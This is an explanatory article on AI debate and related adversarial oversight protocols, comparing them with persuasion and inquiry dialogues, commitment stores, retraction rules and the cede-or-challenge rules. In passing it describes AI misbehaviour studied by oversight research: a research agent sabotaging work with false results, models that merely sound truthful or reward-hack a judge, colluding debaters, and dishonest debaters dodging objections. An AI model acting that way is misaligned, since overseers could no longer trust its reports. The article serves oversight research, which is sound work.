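# Concession and agreement in AI debate and other adversarial oversight protocols

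## Adversarial oversight and the cooperative moves it might allow

In adversarial oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems, two systems argue against each other and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. The best-known of these methods is debate. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker models can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In many versions of debate, the two sides must stay opposed to the end. Other rules could let a debater grant a point, change its answer, agree with its opponent from the outset or say that nobody can settle the question. Researchers are still studying whether such cooperation helps or misleads the judge.

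Oversight of this kind is needed because of how developers train AI systems. People rate a system's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they can't, training produces models that merely sound truthful. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have considered a high-stakes case in which an AI research agent inside an AI company sabotages the work by producing false results.

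*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) arrives at debate by ranking tasks by how hard they are to supervise. The easiest are tasks a person can demonstrate. Next are tasks a person can't perform but can still judge, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. In harder tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice unless somebody points it out. The alleged flaw may itself be spurious, and then somebody has to expose that. Debate continues this series until the dispute reaches something the person can check: one system answers, another attacks the answer, the first replies, and so on. OpenAI's plain-language companion to the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

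The judge reads the exchange and gives the verdict. It may be a person, but people's time is expensive, and much current work uses a weaker model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write that developers may well use a previous-generation model to judge its successor during training.

### The debate game

The simplest version has two debaters, Alice and Bob, and five steps:

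1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each of them states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. Each debater plays to maximise its own probability of winning.

For step 4, Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing" as the winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. If the judge picks Alice with probability *p*, Alice's expected payoff is *p* and Bob's is 1 − *p*. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues had a judge model vote eight times on each exchange, so if six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. (These payoffs add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes them add up to zero without changing either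 player's incentives.) Two debaters who give the same answer are still rivals, because the judge has to name one of them the winner.

Alice and Bob are normally copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, much as Go programs do. Equal strength matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob couldn't expose. After training, developers can stop the game at step 2 and use the answer.

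All this rests on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". One of the paper's examples shows how this works when the claim holds. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below one billion, and the judge can only add and test whether a single number is prime. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to the total, so if the total is false, at least one of them must be false too. Bob says which one. Alice must then divide that half in the same way, and after about thirty divisions they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can test. Alice has to give a false count at every step, while Bob only has to point it out. The debate is short because they pursue only one half of the range at each division.

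The general argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Let H be a judge that can do only quick checks. With a single debater, the judge can confirm a claim *q* if there is a statement *x* for which H(*q*, *x*) is true. With an opponent, there must be an *x* such that H(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true for every possible reply *y*. Each further round adds another "there is a statement such that, for every reply" to the condition. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long it takes.

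Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, and they treat the central claim as an empirical question for any given judge and subject. People may believe whatever they already wanted to hear, or lose track of a long exchange. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that a judge may have no reliable way to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both exceed what the judge can reason through, and that a wider gap between judge and debaters makes this worse.

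### Consultancy, and two kinds of weak judge

To test whether having an opponent helps, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a comparison without one. A single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer before a judge, who can question it. In their design, the consultant must defend one of two candidate answers, chosen at random. Only one of the two is correct, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge receives as much argument in each round as in a debate.

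Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a non-expert relies on a single unreliable expert. The experiment deliberately introduces dishonesty that might otherwise arise unnoticed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that everyday use has the same structure, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. But ordinary assistants, unlike the consultant, aren't instructed to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason, and they also test an open version in which the consultant chooses its own answer. Any lead debate has over the original version may therefore come partly from requiring the consultant to defend wrong answers.

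Researchers also have to make the judge weaker than the debaters, and they have done this in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is to withhold information from the judge. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the debaters read a science-fiction story averaging about 28,000 characters, while the judge sees only their arguments and the short passages they quote, which the software verifies as genuine. Anyone with time to read the story could work out the answer. The second is to show the judge everything but choose a judge who is worse at the task, such as a small model ruling on a mathematics problem argued by larger ones.

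Debate is ultimately meant to help judges who are less able than the debaters. Because the AI systems of 2018 were mostly weaker than people, Irving and colleagues instead hid information from the judge, and said that they had replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". Jiang and colleagues consider this a poor substitute, since a person who has all the relevant facts can still fail to see through a sophisticated argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) likewise distinguishes finding evidence for a judge from helping the judge check an answer they can already see in full.

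The difference also affects how useful a concession could be to the judge. When the dispute is about a hidden story, a certified quotation can settle a point regardless of what the debaters concede. In a dispute over a long proof, there may be nothing to quote, so a judge who cannot follow a step has little evidence except whether the other debater, who can follow it, accepts it.

### Four cooperative moves

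In an invented example, Alice and Bob debate whether a short computer program correctly calculates the average of any list of numbers. The judge can read the program but is a poor programmer. Alice says the program is correct. Bob says it fails on some lists, first because it leaves out the last number, and second because it would have to divide by zero if the list were empty.

Bob's mildest option is to *concede a point*. Alice walks through the program and shows that it does reach the last number. Bob accepts this and drops the objection, but he keeps his answer because a failure on empty lists would be enough to prove him right. The judge now has one objection to examine instead of two.

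Bob could go further and *switch to the other answer*. Alice points to a line that handles empty lists separately and returns zero for them. Bob checks it, finds no other fault and says that the program is correct after all. He loses the game under the 2018 rules, but the judge learns that an opponent with a strong incentive to find a fault has stopped looking for one.

Bob might also have noticed that line before anyone spoke and *endorsed Alice's answer from the start*. Step 2 of the game allows this, and Irving and colleagues consider it an advantage of debate that nobody has to argue for something false. Elasky and colleagues build their protocol around this choice. One model proposes a solution, a critic declares at the outset whether it agrees, and neither may change sides afterwards. Unlike a switch, this kind of endorsement comes before Bob hears Alice's case, so her eloquence cannot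 have produced it.

Finally, Bob could *declare the question unsettled*. For example, the instructions for the program might not specify what the average of an empty list should be, which would make both "correct" and "incorrect" defensible. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward such an admission if the debater successfully argues that it is justified.

Experiments have often ruled out some or all of these options. Irving and colleagues made one player honest and the other a liar in their tests. They noted that human players might otherwise both prefer to tell the truth, and an honest player who beats every liar shows that honesty is the best strategy. Jiang and colleagues define debate so that each side defends its initial answer and neither can concede. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, guard against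 a subtler kind of agreement. Their debaters are models that developers have trained to be truthful, which might drift towards saying the same thing in different words while appearing to disagree. The experimenters therefore require each debater to keep its arguments in line with a general stance on the topic.

### The dilemma

When two debaters defend opposing answers and only one is correct, a ban on conceding forces one of them to defend a wrong answer to the end of the debate. Bob may see that the program handles empty lists, but he must still argue against it. If training rewards him whenever the judge believes him, he gets better at making false objections look sound. The judge also learns less from his objections, because he would have raised some objection whatever he thought of the program.

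*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) argues, however, that a lie requires the speaker to believe the claim false, so a debater can defend a wrong answer without lying. A debater who sincerely accepted the wrong answer might defend it as ably as its opponent defends the right one, and the judge could then not rely on the central claim of debate. The paper uses "belief" to mean only a stable answer. It puts each question to a model five times, paraphrases it, and keeps only the questions on which the model's answer stays the same. A debater may therefore have to argue against its own belief, in this sense, even when its assigned answer is correct.

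Allowing debaters to agree carries a different risk. Suppose the line that handles empty lists comes after the line that divides, so the program crashes before reaching it. Alice is wrong, but Bob glances at the line, assumes it is sufficient and agrees with her. The judge, who could not have found the mistake alone, now hears two better programmers endorse the same wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this false agreement the "agreement trap". It is a particular worry when the debaters are copies of one model, since copies are likely to overlook the same things. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making the reasoning of AI agents auditable, therefore requires that a critic succeed by finding faults, not by reaching agreement.

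Debaters can also get worse at checking each other during training. Irving and colleagues imagine a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because there are none left to catch, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Irving and colleagues are equally wary of rewarding both debaters for apparent honesty, because the pair could collude. Jiang and colleagues, who do let their models adopt each other's answers, assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They accept that a fundamentally dishonest model would threaten their protocol about as much as it threatens debate.

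Telling a debater that it may agree is not enough either. In the 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that tells the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to flaws that matter. But the critic's reward was still the share of the judge's votes that did not go to the solution. If the critic truthfully confirms a correct solution and the judge believes it, the critic therefore receives almost no reward.

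## Persuasion, inquiry and the rules of commitment

Under such a reward, agreeing amounts to losing, whereas participants in other kinds of conversation work towards agreement. In their 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*, the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classified dialogues by the situation they start from, the goal the participants share, and what each wants individually.

### Types of dialogue

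A *persuasion dialogue* starts from a conflict of opinion. The participants share the goal of resolving it, and each wants to do so by winning the other over. By Walton's definition in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, Alice rationally persuades Bob of a claim if he did not accept it before, she presents a valid argument for it, and he accepts every premise. Bob must then accept the claim too, unless he can find a further argument against it. Alice may use any point Bob concedes as a premise in her next argument, so he has a reason to concede as little as possible. Prakken, in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, adds that the winner is always somebody who has kept their original view. This makes persuasion between two people a zero-sum game, which Prakken suggests may be the main difference between persuasion and inquiry.

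In an *inquiry dialogue*, nobody knows the answer at the start, and the participants work together to prove or disprove a hypothesis. They also succeed if they establish that the evidence is insufficient to do either. In the strict form that Walton describes, they draw conclusions only from premises they can firmly accept, so that nobody will have to reopen the question later. He calls such a dialogue *cumulative*, meaning that once the participants accept a statement as true, it stays accepted until the end. If Bob finds a flaw in his own objection, he contributes to the inquiry, whereas in a persuasion dialogue he would have weakened his own case.

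The remaining types include negotiation, in which people with conflicting interests look for a settlement they can all accept. In information-seeking, one participant needs information that another has. In deliberation, a group facing a practical choice tries to agree on what to do. In an eristic dialogue, or quarrel, the participants attack each other verbally. Later authors added discovery, in which participants look for the hypothesis most worth testing. A conversation can also shift from one type to another. Two people deliberating about how to hang a picture may start to negotiate over who fetches the hammer.

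### Commitment stores

In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin gave each speaker in a dialogue a commitment store, a public record of the statements that the speaker can be held to. Making a statement adds it to the store, and withdrawing it removes it. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, describes the store as a kind of reconstructed profile of the speaker's beliefs, but a speaker's commitments can differ from their beliefs. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, gives the example of a defendant who knows he is guilty and publicly maintains his innocence. An AI debater assigned an answer to defend may likewise not believe it. The judge can still check the debater's commitments, even though it cannot inspect the debater's beliefs.

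Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, distinguishes two ways a statement can enter the store. An *assertion* is a statement the speaker must defend when challenged. A *mere concession* carries no such duty and only lets the other side use the statement in an argument. Every assertion is also a concession, since a speaker who asserts something can hardly object when the opponent builds on it. But if Bob merely concedes that the program reaches the last number in the list, perhaps because he took Alice's word for it, Alice cannot demand that he prove it. Krabbe treats that demand as a subtle form of the straw man fallacy, because Bob never undertook to defend the point.

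When Bob concedes a step in Krabbe's sense, he only agrees not to contest it, and he may not have checked it. This limits what a judge who cannot follow the proof can learn from his concession.

Dialogue systems differ on whether silence counts as concession. In most, a speaker concedes only by saying so. But in a game that the philosopher Mackenzie published in 1979, which Prakken reviews, a claim goes into the hearer's commitment store as well as the speaker's, and stays there until the hearer challenges it. A debater who ignored a weak claim to save words would be committed to it. Some versions of AI debate avoid this problem with a cede-or-challenge rule, which requires the debater to say whether they accept or dispute a claim.

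### The problem of retraction

If speakers can withdraw anything at any time, their commitment stores are of little use. Krabbe imagines somebody who agrees that a man is trustworthy, hears an argument that relies on it, and then wonders aloud whether the man is trustworthy after all. The speaker does not deny having agreed, but the other side has lost a premise it was counting on and can lose the next one in the same way. Hamblin's game has this weakness. It has no explicit rules for winning and losing, and Walton points out that a participant could keep answering "no commitment" to every question.

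Banning retraction would be no better, because a persuasion dialogue can succeed only if one side gives up its claim or the other gives up its doubt. Holding on to a claim against cogent arguments is unreasonable, and people who have contradicted themselves can correct the contradiction only by retracting something. Under a ban, an AI debater that noticed its own mistake would have to either defend it or keep quiet about it.

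Krabbe concludes that no single rule will do. The rules should depend partly on the type of dialogue, with more freedom to retract in deliberation than in inquiry. Persuasion itself comes in a permissive form, in which the participants explore what really matters to each of them, and a rigorous form, in which they settle one issue on the basis of what they have explicitly said. The rules should also depend on what the speaker wants to take back:

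| Commitment | May the speaker withdraw it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Yes, without giving a reason | The speaker loses the dispute, or that part of it |
| Supporting reason | Yes, except in the most rigorous dialogues | The argument it belonged to goes too |
| Free concession | Yes, in permissive dialogues, without giving a reason | The speaker's own arguments may suffer |
| Presumption, which holds until somebody produces evidence against it | Yes, but the speaker must justify doing so | The burden of proof moves to the speaker |
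| Fixed concession, such as a principle both sides have agreed to argue from | No | Withdrawing it ends the dialogue |

Krabbe thus allows many retractions but makes them have consequences for the speaker's other arguments. Suppose Alice cites a set of automated tests to support the program. Bob replies that the program failed one of the tests in that set. Alice may say that she no longer trusts the tests, but she then loses her own argument along with his, because both relied on them. (In Krabbe's version, two people argue about skating weather from the same almanac.) She doesn't have to explain her change of mind, but the loss of her own argument gives her a reason to hesitate before retracting.

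He also describes how to combine the permissive and rigorous forms, a method he and Walton had worked out in their book. If Alice refuses to concede something that Bob thinks follows from her position, he can demand a short rigorous dialogue on that point alone, with no retractions until it is over. If he wins, she must concede the point. She can retract it later only if she also retracts at least one of the earlier concessions he used to win. Without this requirement, she could lose the dialogue and then go back to the same position she held before it.

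### One dispute under persuasion rules

Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, turns these ideas into an exact set of rules for persuasion. The players have five moves:

- *Claim p* adds *p* to the speaker's store.
- *Why p* asks for a reason and leaves both stores as they are.
- *p since q* offers *q* as a reason for *p* and adds both to the speaker's store.
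- *Concede p* adds *p* to the store of the player who concedes it.
- *Retract p* removes *p* from the speaker's store.

After the opening move, every move replies to a particular earlier move by the other player, either attacking it or surrendering to it. *Why* and *since* are attacks, while *concede* and *retract* are surrenders. A player cannot go back and attack what they have just conceded, but they can concede one premise of an argument and attack the rest.

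The rules also determine who is ahead at any moment. A move stands if the other player has given in to it, or if none of the attacks on it currently stands. Giving in to an argument means conceding its conclusion; conceding a premise is not enough. The player who made the opening claim is ahead as long as that claim stands.

This example again uses the version of Alice and Bob's program that divides before it reaches the line for empty lists, but this time Bob has noticed the mistake. In the table, *line* stands for "the program has a line for empty lists" and *order* for "the division comes before that line".

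| Move | Alice's store | Bob's store | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice: claim *correct* | *correct* | empty | Alice |
| 2. Bob: why *correct* | *correct* | empty | Bob |
| 3. Alice: *correct* since *line* | *correct*, *line* | empty | Alice |
| 4. Bob: concede *line* | *correct*, *line* | *line* | Alice |
| 5. Bob: *not correct* since *order* | *correct*, *line* | *line*, *order*, *not correct* | Bob |
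| 6. Alice: concede *order* | *correct*, *line*, *order* | *line*, *order*, *not correct* | Bob |
| 7. Alice: retract *correct* | *line*, *order* | *line*, *order*, *not correct* | Bob |

Bob's concession at move 4 does not weaken his position, because he has another way to attack the argument. It also shows observers that the existence of the line is no longer in dispute. Alice's retraction at move 7 ends the matter, but she was already behind. Prakken keeps a running score because if only a retraction could decide the outcome, a player could avoid losing by arguing until the other one got tired. In his later chapter, he acknowledges that players under these rules can still lie and can put off defeat by continuing to attack.

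### The same dispute as an inquiry

*An Inquiry Dialogue System* (Black and Hunter, 2009) describes a system intended for medicine, where people with different knowledge must pool it to reach a decision. Its three moves are to *open* an inquiry into a question, *assert* an argument, and *close*, which signals that the participant has nothing to add. The inquiry ends when both participants close one after the other.

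An argument consists of a conclusion and the facts and rules that support it. Asserting the argument adds the facts and rules to the speaker's store, but not the conclusion. Each fact or rule has a rank, and an argument is only as strong as its lowest-ranked part. The participants build a tree of arguments, with each counterargument below the argument it defeats. The outcome depends on whether the argument at the top survives when the inquiry ends.

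Suppose that Bob's information outranks Alice's rule of thumb that a program with a line for empty lists is correct. The dispute then goes as follows:

| Move | Alice's store | Bob's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice: open an inquiry into *correct* | empty | empty |
| 2. Bob: close, having no argument for *correct* | empty | empty |
| 3. Alice: assert *correct*, from *line* and "if *line*, then *correct*" | *line*; "if *line*, then *correct*" | empty |
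| 4. Bob: assert *not correct*, from *order* and "if *order*, then *not correct*" | *line*; "if *line*, then *correct*" | *order*; "if *order*, then *not correct*" |
| 5. Alice: close | *line*; "if *line*, then *correct*" | *order*; "if *order*, then *not correct*" |
| 6. Bob: close | *line*; "if *line*, then *correct*" | *order*; "if *order*, then *not correct*" |

(Black and Hunter also give the participants a strategy that would have them open smaller inquiries in search of further arguments before closing. Those would not affect the result here, so the table omits them.)

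Bob's argument defeats Alice's, and the inquiry ends without a surviving argument that the program is correct. Nobody has conceded or retracted anything, because the system has no moves for either and the commitment stores can only grow. Alice doesn't need to retract because she never committed herself to the conclusion. Her statements that the line exists and that such lines usually make a program correct can stay in her store. Bob doesn't need to concede because each participant may already build arguments from the other's store.

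Participants in this system can defeat their own arguments. In one of Black and Hunter's worked examples, an agent asserts an argument and, on its next turn, supplies a better-supported fact that defeats it. In another, a surgeon's software agent asks whether a patient should have a mammogram. The patient's agent reports a kind of breast pain, which counts in favour, and then a pregnancy, which counts against and settles the question. In a persuasion dialogue, an agent arguing for the mammogram would have had good reason not to mention the pregnancy. Walton observes that participants in persuasion put forward only the information that helps their own side.

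Black and Hunter prove that the result of such an inquiry always matches what a single agent would conclude if it held both participants' beliefs. The proof assumes that both agents follow the prescribed strategy, which is to share whatever is relevant and never make anything up. That is a lot to assume about the AI systems that adversarial oversight is meant to check. If it were true, two systems could still correct each other's honest mistakes, but a judge would not need an opponent to expose lies.

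### Investigation without proof

Much cooperative truth-seeking is looser than Walton's strict inquiry. In *Investigations And The Critical Discussion Model*, Blair (2006) describes an *epistemic investigation*, which begins with a question that has at least two plausible but incompatible answers. The investigators collect arguments for and against each answer, criticise them, and repair or abandon the ones that fail. They may also reformulate an answer to avoid an objection and start again with the new version. They repeat this for as long as their resources allow, then judge how well supported each answer is. No one has a position to protect, so every investigator argues both for and against the answers.

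Blair keeps this separate from Walton's inquiry, which he describes as a search for proof. His account shows why Walton's model would be too strict for ordinary investigation, though he doesn't say the model is wrong. A programmer looking for a fault accepts one explanation, tests it, drops it and tries another. If she could accept only what she would never have to take back, she could hardly begin. Walton allows for this by treating strict inquiry as one end of a spectrum. He says that where opinions conflict and the evidence is uncertain, the participants still cooperate but may later give up what they accepted.

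Black and Hunter's system lies between the two. Its conclusions can change, because a new argument can always defeat an old one, but statements cannot be removed from the record. If Alice misreads the program and asserts that a line exists when it doesn't, she or Bob can only outweigh the statement with a better argument. This is less convenient for Alice than a retraction, but a judge reading the record could see what she had said before.

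Blair also complicates the contrast between persuasion and inquiry by noting that an investigation can be redescribed as a series of persuasion dialogues, one for each possible answer. One role defends the answer, the other attacks it, and a revised argument counts as a concession. The moves would be much the same under either description, but the participants' goals would differ. In AI debate, those goals depend heavily on how training rewards the participants.

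### Where AI debate fits

AI debate shares features with both persuasion and inquiry but fits neither exactly. Like persuasion, it usually starts from a conflict of opinion, although the experimenters may have created that conflict by assigning the answers. But each debater is trying to win the judge's verdict, so Alice gains nothing by changing Bob's mind if the judge still sides with him. The judge wants to find the truth, which is closer to the goal of an inquiry.

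Walton puts debate in a category of its own for a similar reason. He was writing about human debates, such as those in parliaments, where each side aims to persuade an audience or a referee. Arguments can succeed in such debates without being very rational, and he warns that the logical quality of debates varies widely. Prakken makes a related distinction within persuasion, between *pure persuasion*, where the participants' commitments fully determine who has won, and *conflict resolution*, where they do not and a third party may decide, as when a court convicts a suspect who has maintained his innocence to the end.

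A judge changes the effect of a concession. In pure persuasion, the dispute ends once Bob accepts Alice's main claim, but in an AI debate the judge still has to decide how to treat his acceptance, and could rule against them both if the rules allowed it. A judge also changes the effect of smaller concessions. By Walton's definition, Alice must argue from premises accepted by the person she is persuading, who in a debate is the judge. A premise that Bob has conceded therefore helps her only if the judge also accepts it or the rules require the judge to treat it as settled. Disagreement resolution is closer to an ordinary persuasion dialogue, since the two models may adopt each other's answers.

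An audience can also make commitments matter more. Walton argues that a rule obliging participants in a persuasion dialogue to defend each claim is useful when a third party is listening. He is answering the objection that participants hardly need the rule, because an undefended claim fails to persuade anyway. When there is an audience, a side that cannot defend a claim it has made looks weak, and the challenges and replies help the audience judge which side has the better case.

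Trials are his example of persuasion before a third party, and they also show how adversaries can cooperate while still opposing each other. Suppose a cyclist sues a driver after a collision. Both sides accept that it happened at a certain junction at six in the evening, in the rain, but they disagree about who had the green light. Their lawyers can *stipulate* the agreed facts, which means formally declaring that neither side disputes them. The judge then tells the jury to take those facts as established, so nobody calls witnesses to prove them and the rest of the trial deals with who had the green light.

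This is a mixed dialogue. The lawyers cooperate to settle what they will not dispute, then argue about the rest as opponents. In Krabbe's terms, a stipulation works much like a fixed concession, since both sides agree to it for the whole trial. Courts generally hold the parties to their stipulations, though a judge may release a side that has a good reason to withdraw. Jurors can focus on the disputed point without worrying that the cyclist's lawyer will deny midway through the trial that it was raining.

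Alice and Bob could likewise stipulate that the program reaches the last number in the list and argue only about empty lists. A judge who is a poor programmer would then have much less code to follow. But a stipulated fact may be false. Lawyers sometimes stipulate to a fact because it isn't worth disputing, or because they don't want the jury to hear the evidence in detail. If both sides are wrong about the rain, the jury will hear no evidence that corrects the mistake.

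## Conceding a point while the contest goes on

Lawyers usually agree on their stipulations before the argument begins, but a debater may discover halfway through that one of its claims is wrong, or that an objection to it is right. The rules determine what the debater may concede at that point and what penalty it incurs for doing so.

### Why switching arguments loses

In the 2018 game, a debater who abandons its main argument loses. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who heard only these answers would choose Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

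Suppose Alice had said "Wait, no...Hawaii!" instead of mentioning the passport. Hawaii may be the best of the three, since it is warm and an American needs no passport to go there. Alice would still lose, because Bob only had to name somewhere better than Alaska, and he did.

Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they justify the rule by what training should produce. If Alice opens with Alaska and loses, training makes her less likely to open with it again. At equilibrium, when neither debater can do better by changing strategy, both already lead with their best arguments, so a debater that needs to switch must have opened badly. If switching carried no penalty, Alice could open with a weak answer and replace it whenever Bob found the flaw.

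The rule also keeps a debate to a single line of argument. That line is good evidence about the whole question only if both debaters chose their best move at each step.

All this depends on training getting close to such an equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments on mathematics problems are somewhat encouraging. When they trained a single model directly on a judge's ratings, the ratings kept rising while accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate experimentally, worries that models will become persuasive faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify.

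Debaters can still give up lesser points. Alice can grant that Bali has nicer beaches and win with her argument about the passport. She also doesn't have to answer everything Bob says, because refuting one of his arguments is enough. The judge therefore can't treat her silence on a point as agreement, since she may have skipped it for one that is easier to refute. In competitive debating between people, though, judges penalise a side that leaves an argument unanswered.

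### When silence is an admission

Irving and colleagues also describe a game in which silence amounts to a concession. Two people argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, and each debater may reveal only one pixel of it. Alice says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle.

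If Alice lied about the colour of a pixel, Bob could reveal that pixel and win. Irving and colleagues conclude that if Bob doesn't reveal it, he is admitting that "Alice is telling the truth". They played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie.

The inference works because Bob can see the true colour and because a revealed pixel, like a certified quotation, settles the matter for any judge. In a long proof, Bob might know that a step was false and still say nothing because he doubted he could make the judge understand why.

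### Fixing the lie in advance

To test debate quantitatively, Irving and colleagues replaced the people with programs and the photographs with handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. The judge was an image classifier they had trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its bright pixels. The two players took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the player arguing for the false digit could choose misleading ones.

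In one version, the liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel was revealed and stick to it. In the other, the liar won if the judge preferred any wrong digit at the end, which is equivalent to letting the liar name its digit after the last pixel. The liar had nine false digits to choose from in both versions, so the difference was when it had to choose.

| Pixels | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, liar free to change | Honest player wins, lie fixed in advance |
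|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A liar that can wait may notice that the pixels so far happen to resemble a 3 and choose more that support it, whereas a liar that has already said 8 must make 8 look right while the honest player picks pixels to rule it out. The experimenters favoured the liar with the fixed digit by playing out all nine possible lies for each image and giving it the win if any of them worked. Most of the successful lies were 8s and 9s. The honest player was also at a disadvantage because it could reveal only bright pixels, so it couldn't show the judge a dark gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

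The experiment shows how much a liar can gain from changing its story, but it did not measure the harm that forbidding changes can do. The honest player always knew the right digit, so the rule never forced it to defend a mistake.

### The cede-or-challenge rules

In 2019, a team at OpenAI looked for rules that would let debaters concede small points without letting dishonest debaters evade objections. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe in *Writeup* what had gone wrong when people debated freely. The questions were physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or respond with a new one, and judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

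The team's new rules forced a response to every objection:

1. *Arguments.* Both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four claims each, in no more than 250 characters.
2. *Objections.* Each debater objects to the other's argument, again in no more than 250 characters. An objection may concern a single claim or the way the claims fit together.
3. *Cede or challenge.* For each objection, the debater who receives it either cedes it, which adds it to their own argument, or challenges it.
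4. *Recursion.* One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, in which one debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection. Whoever wins the new round wins the whole debate.
5. *Arbitration.* If nobody challenges an objection, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides. The question is whether the claim with the objection added is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone.

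To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

Barnes and colleagues demonstrate the rules with a counting problem. The dishonest debater claims there are nine prime numbers up to 20, but there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). Four of them are above 10, so to reach nine the debater also claims there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four.

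The dishonest debater could cede this objection, but the two counts of four would then add up to eight, which contradicts their own answer. They challenge it instead, so the second round is about the count up to 10. To defend that count, they claim that there are two primes "between 5 and 10", which is true if 5 is included and false if it isn't. Under cross-examination, they commit to numbers greater than 5. The honest debater objects that only one prime fits, and the last round is about this objection. The judge now has to check only the numbers from 6 to 10. The only prime among them is 7, so the honest debater wins the whole debate.

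Ceding did serious damage here because the whole answer depended on the disputed count. If the dishonest debater had also remarked that all these primes are odd, they could have ceded the objection that 2 is even and lost almost nothing.

### How the judge should read a ceded objection

Sometimes the debaters cede every objection before the rounds run out. The judge is then told to assume that a debate about any ceded objection would more likely than not have ended with the judge accepting it, and that there is no other obvious objection the judge would probably have accepted. The judge also assumes throughout that at least one debater is completely honest, so anything both debaters accept counts as true.

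Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this was not the right way to interpret ceded objections. The problem is that debaters choose what to cede based on what will help them win. Suppose Bob raises one objection to Alice's argument. Let *w* be Alice's probability of winning the debate if she challenges the objection, and *c* her probability if she cedes it. She should challenge when *w* is greater than *c* and cede when *w* is less than *c*. But the judge takes her ceding to mean that *w* is below one half.

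Suppose Alice is right and has a 90% chance of winning. Bob raises a false objection to a side issue. If they debated it, the judge would side with Alice 85% of the time. If she concedes it, her argument looks slightly worse, but she still has an 88% chance of winning. So she concedes the objection, though she knows it is false. The judge assumes it would probably have succeeded, when its real chance was 15%. By objecting, Bob has raised his chance of winning from 10% to 12%.

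The same reasoning gives different moves for other objections:

| Objection to Alice's argument | Chance of winning if she challenges | Chance of winning if she cedes | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, about a side issue | 85% | 88% | Cede |
| False, about a central claim | 85% | 60% | Challenge |
| True, about a side issue | 20% | 88% | Cede |
| True, about a central claim | 20% | 10% | Challenge |

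In these cases, Alice's move depends entirely on how important the issue is. She concedes one false objection and challenges the other, although she thinks both are wrong. The judge can learn from her choice how she estimates her odds, which may have little to do with what she believes.

The judge can't simply correct for this either, because Alice's odds depend on how the judge reacts. If the judge treats a ceded objection as probably valid, her odds after ceding might drop from 88% to 80%, and she would then challenge the false objection about the side issue. If judges learned that debaters often cede trivial objections to avoid a fight, they would give concessions less weight, and ceding would become attractive again. Barnes and colleagues recognised this circularity but had not settled how the judge should respond.

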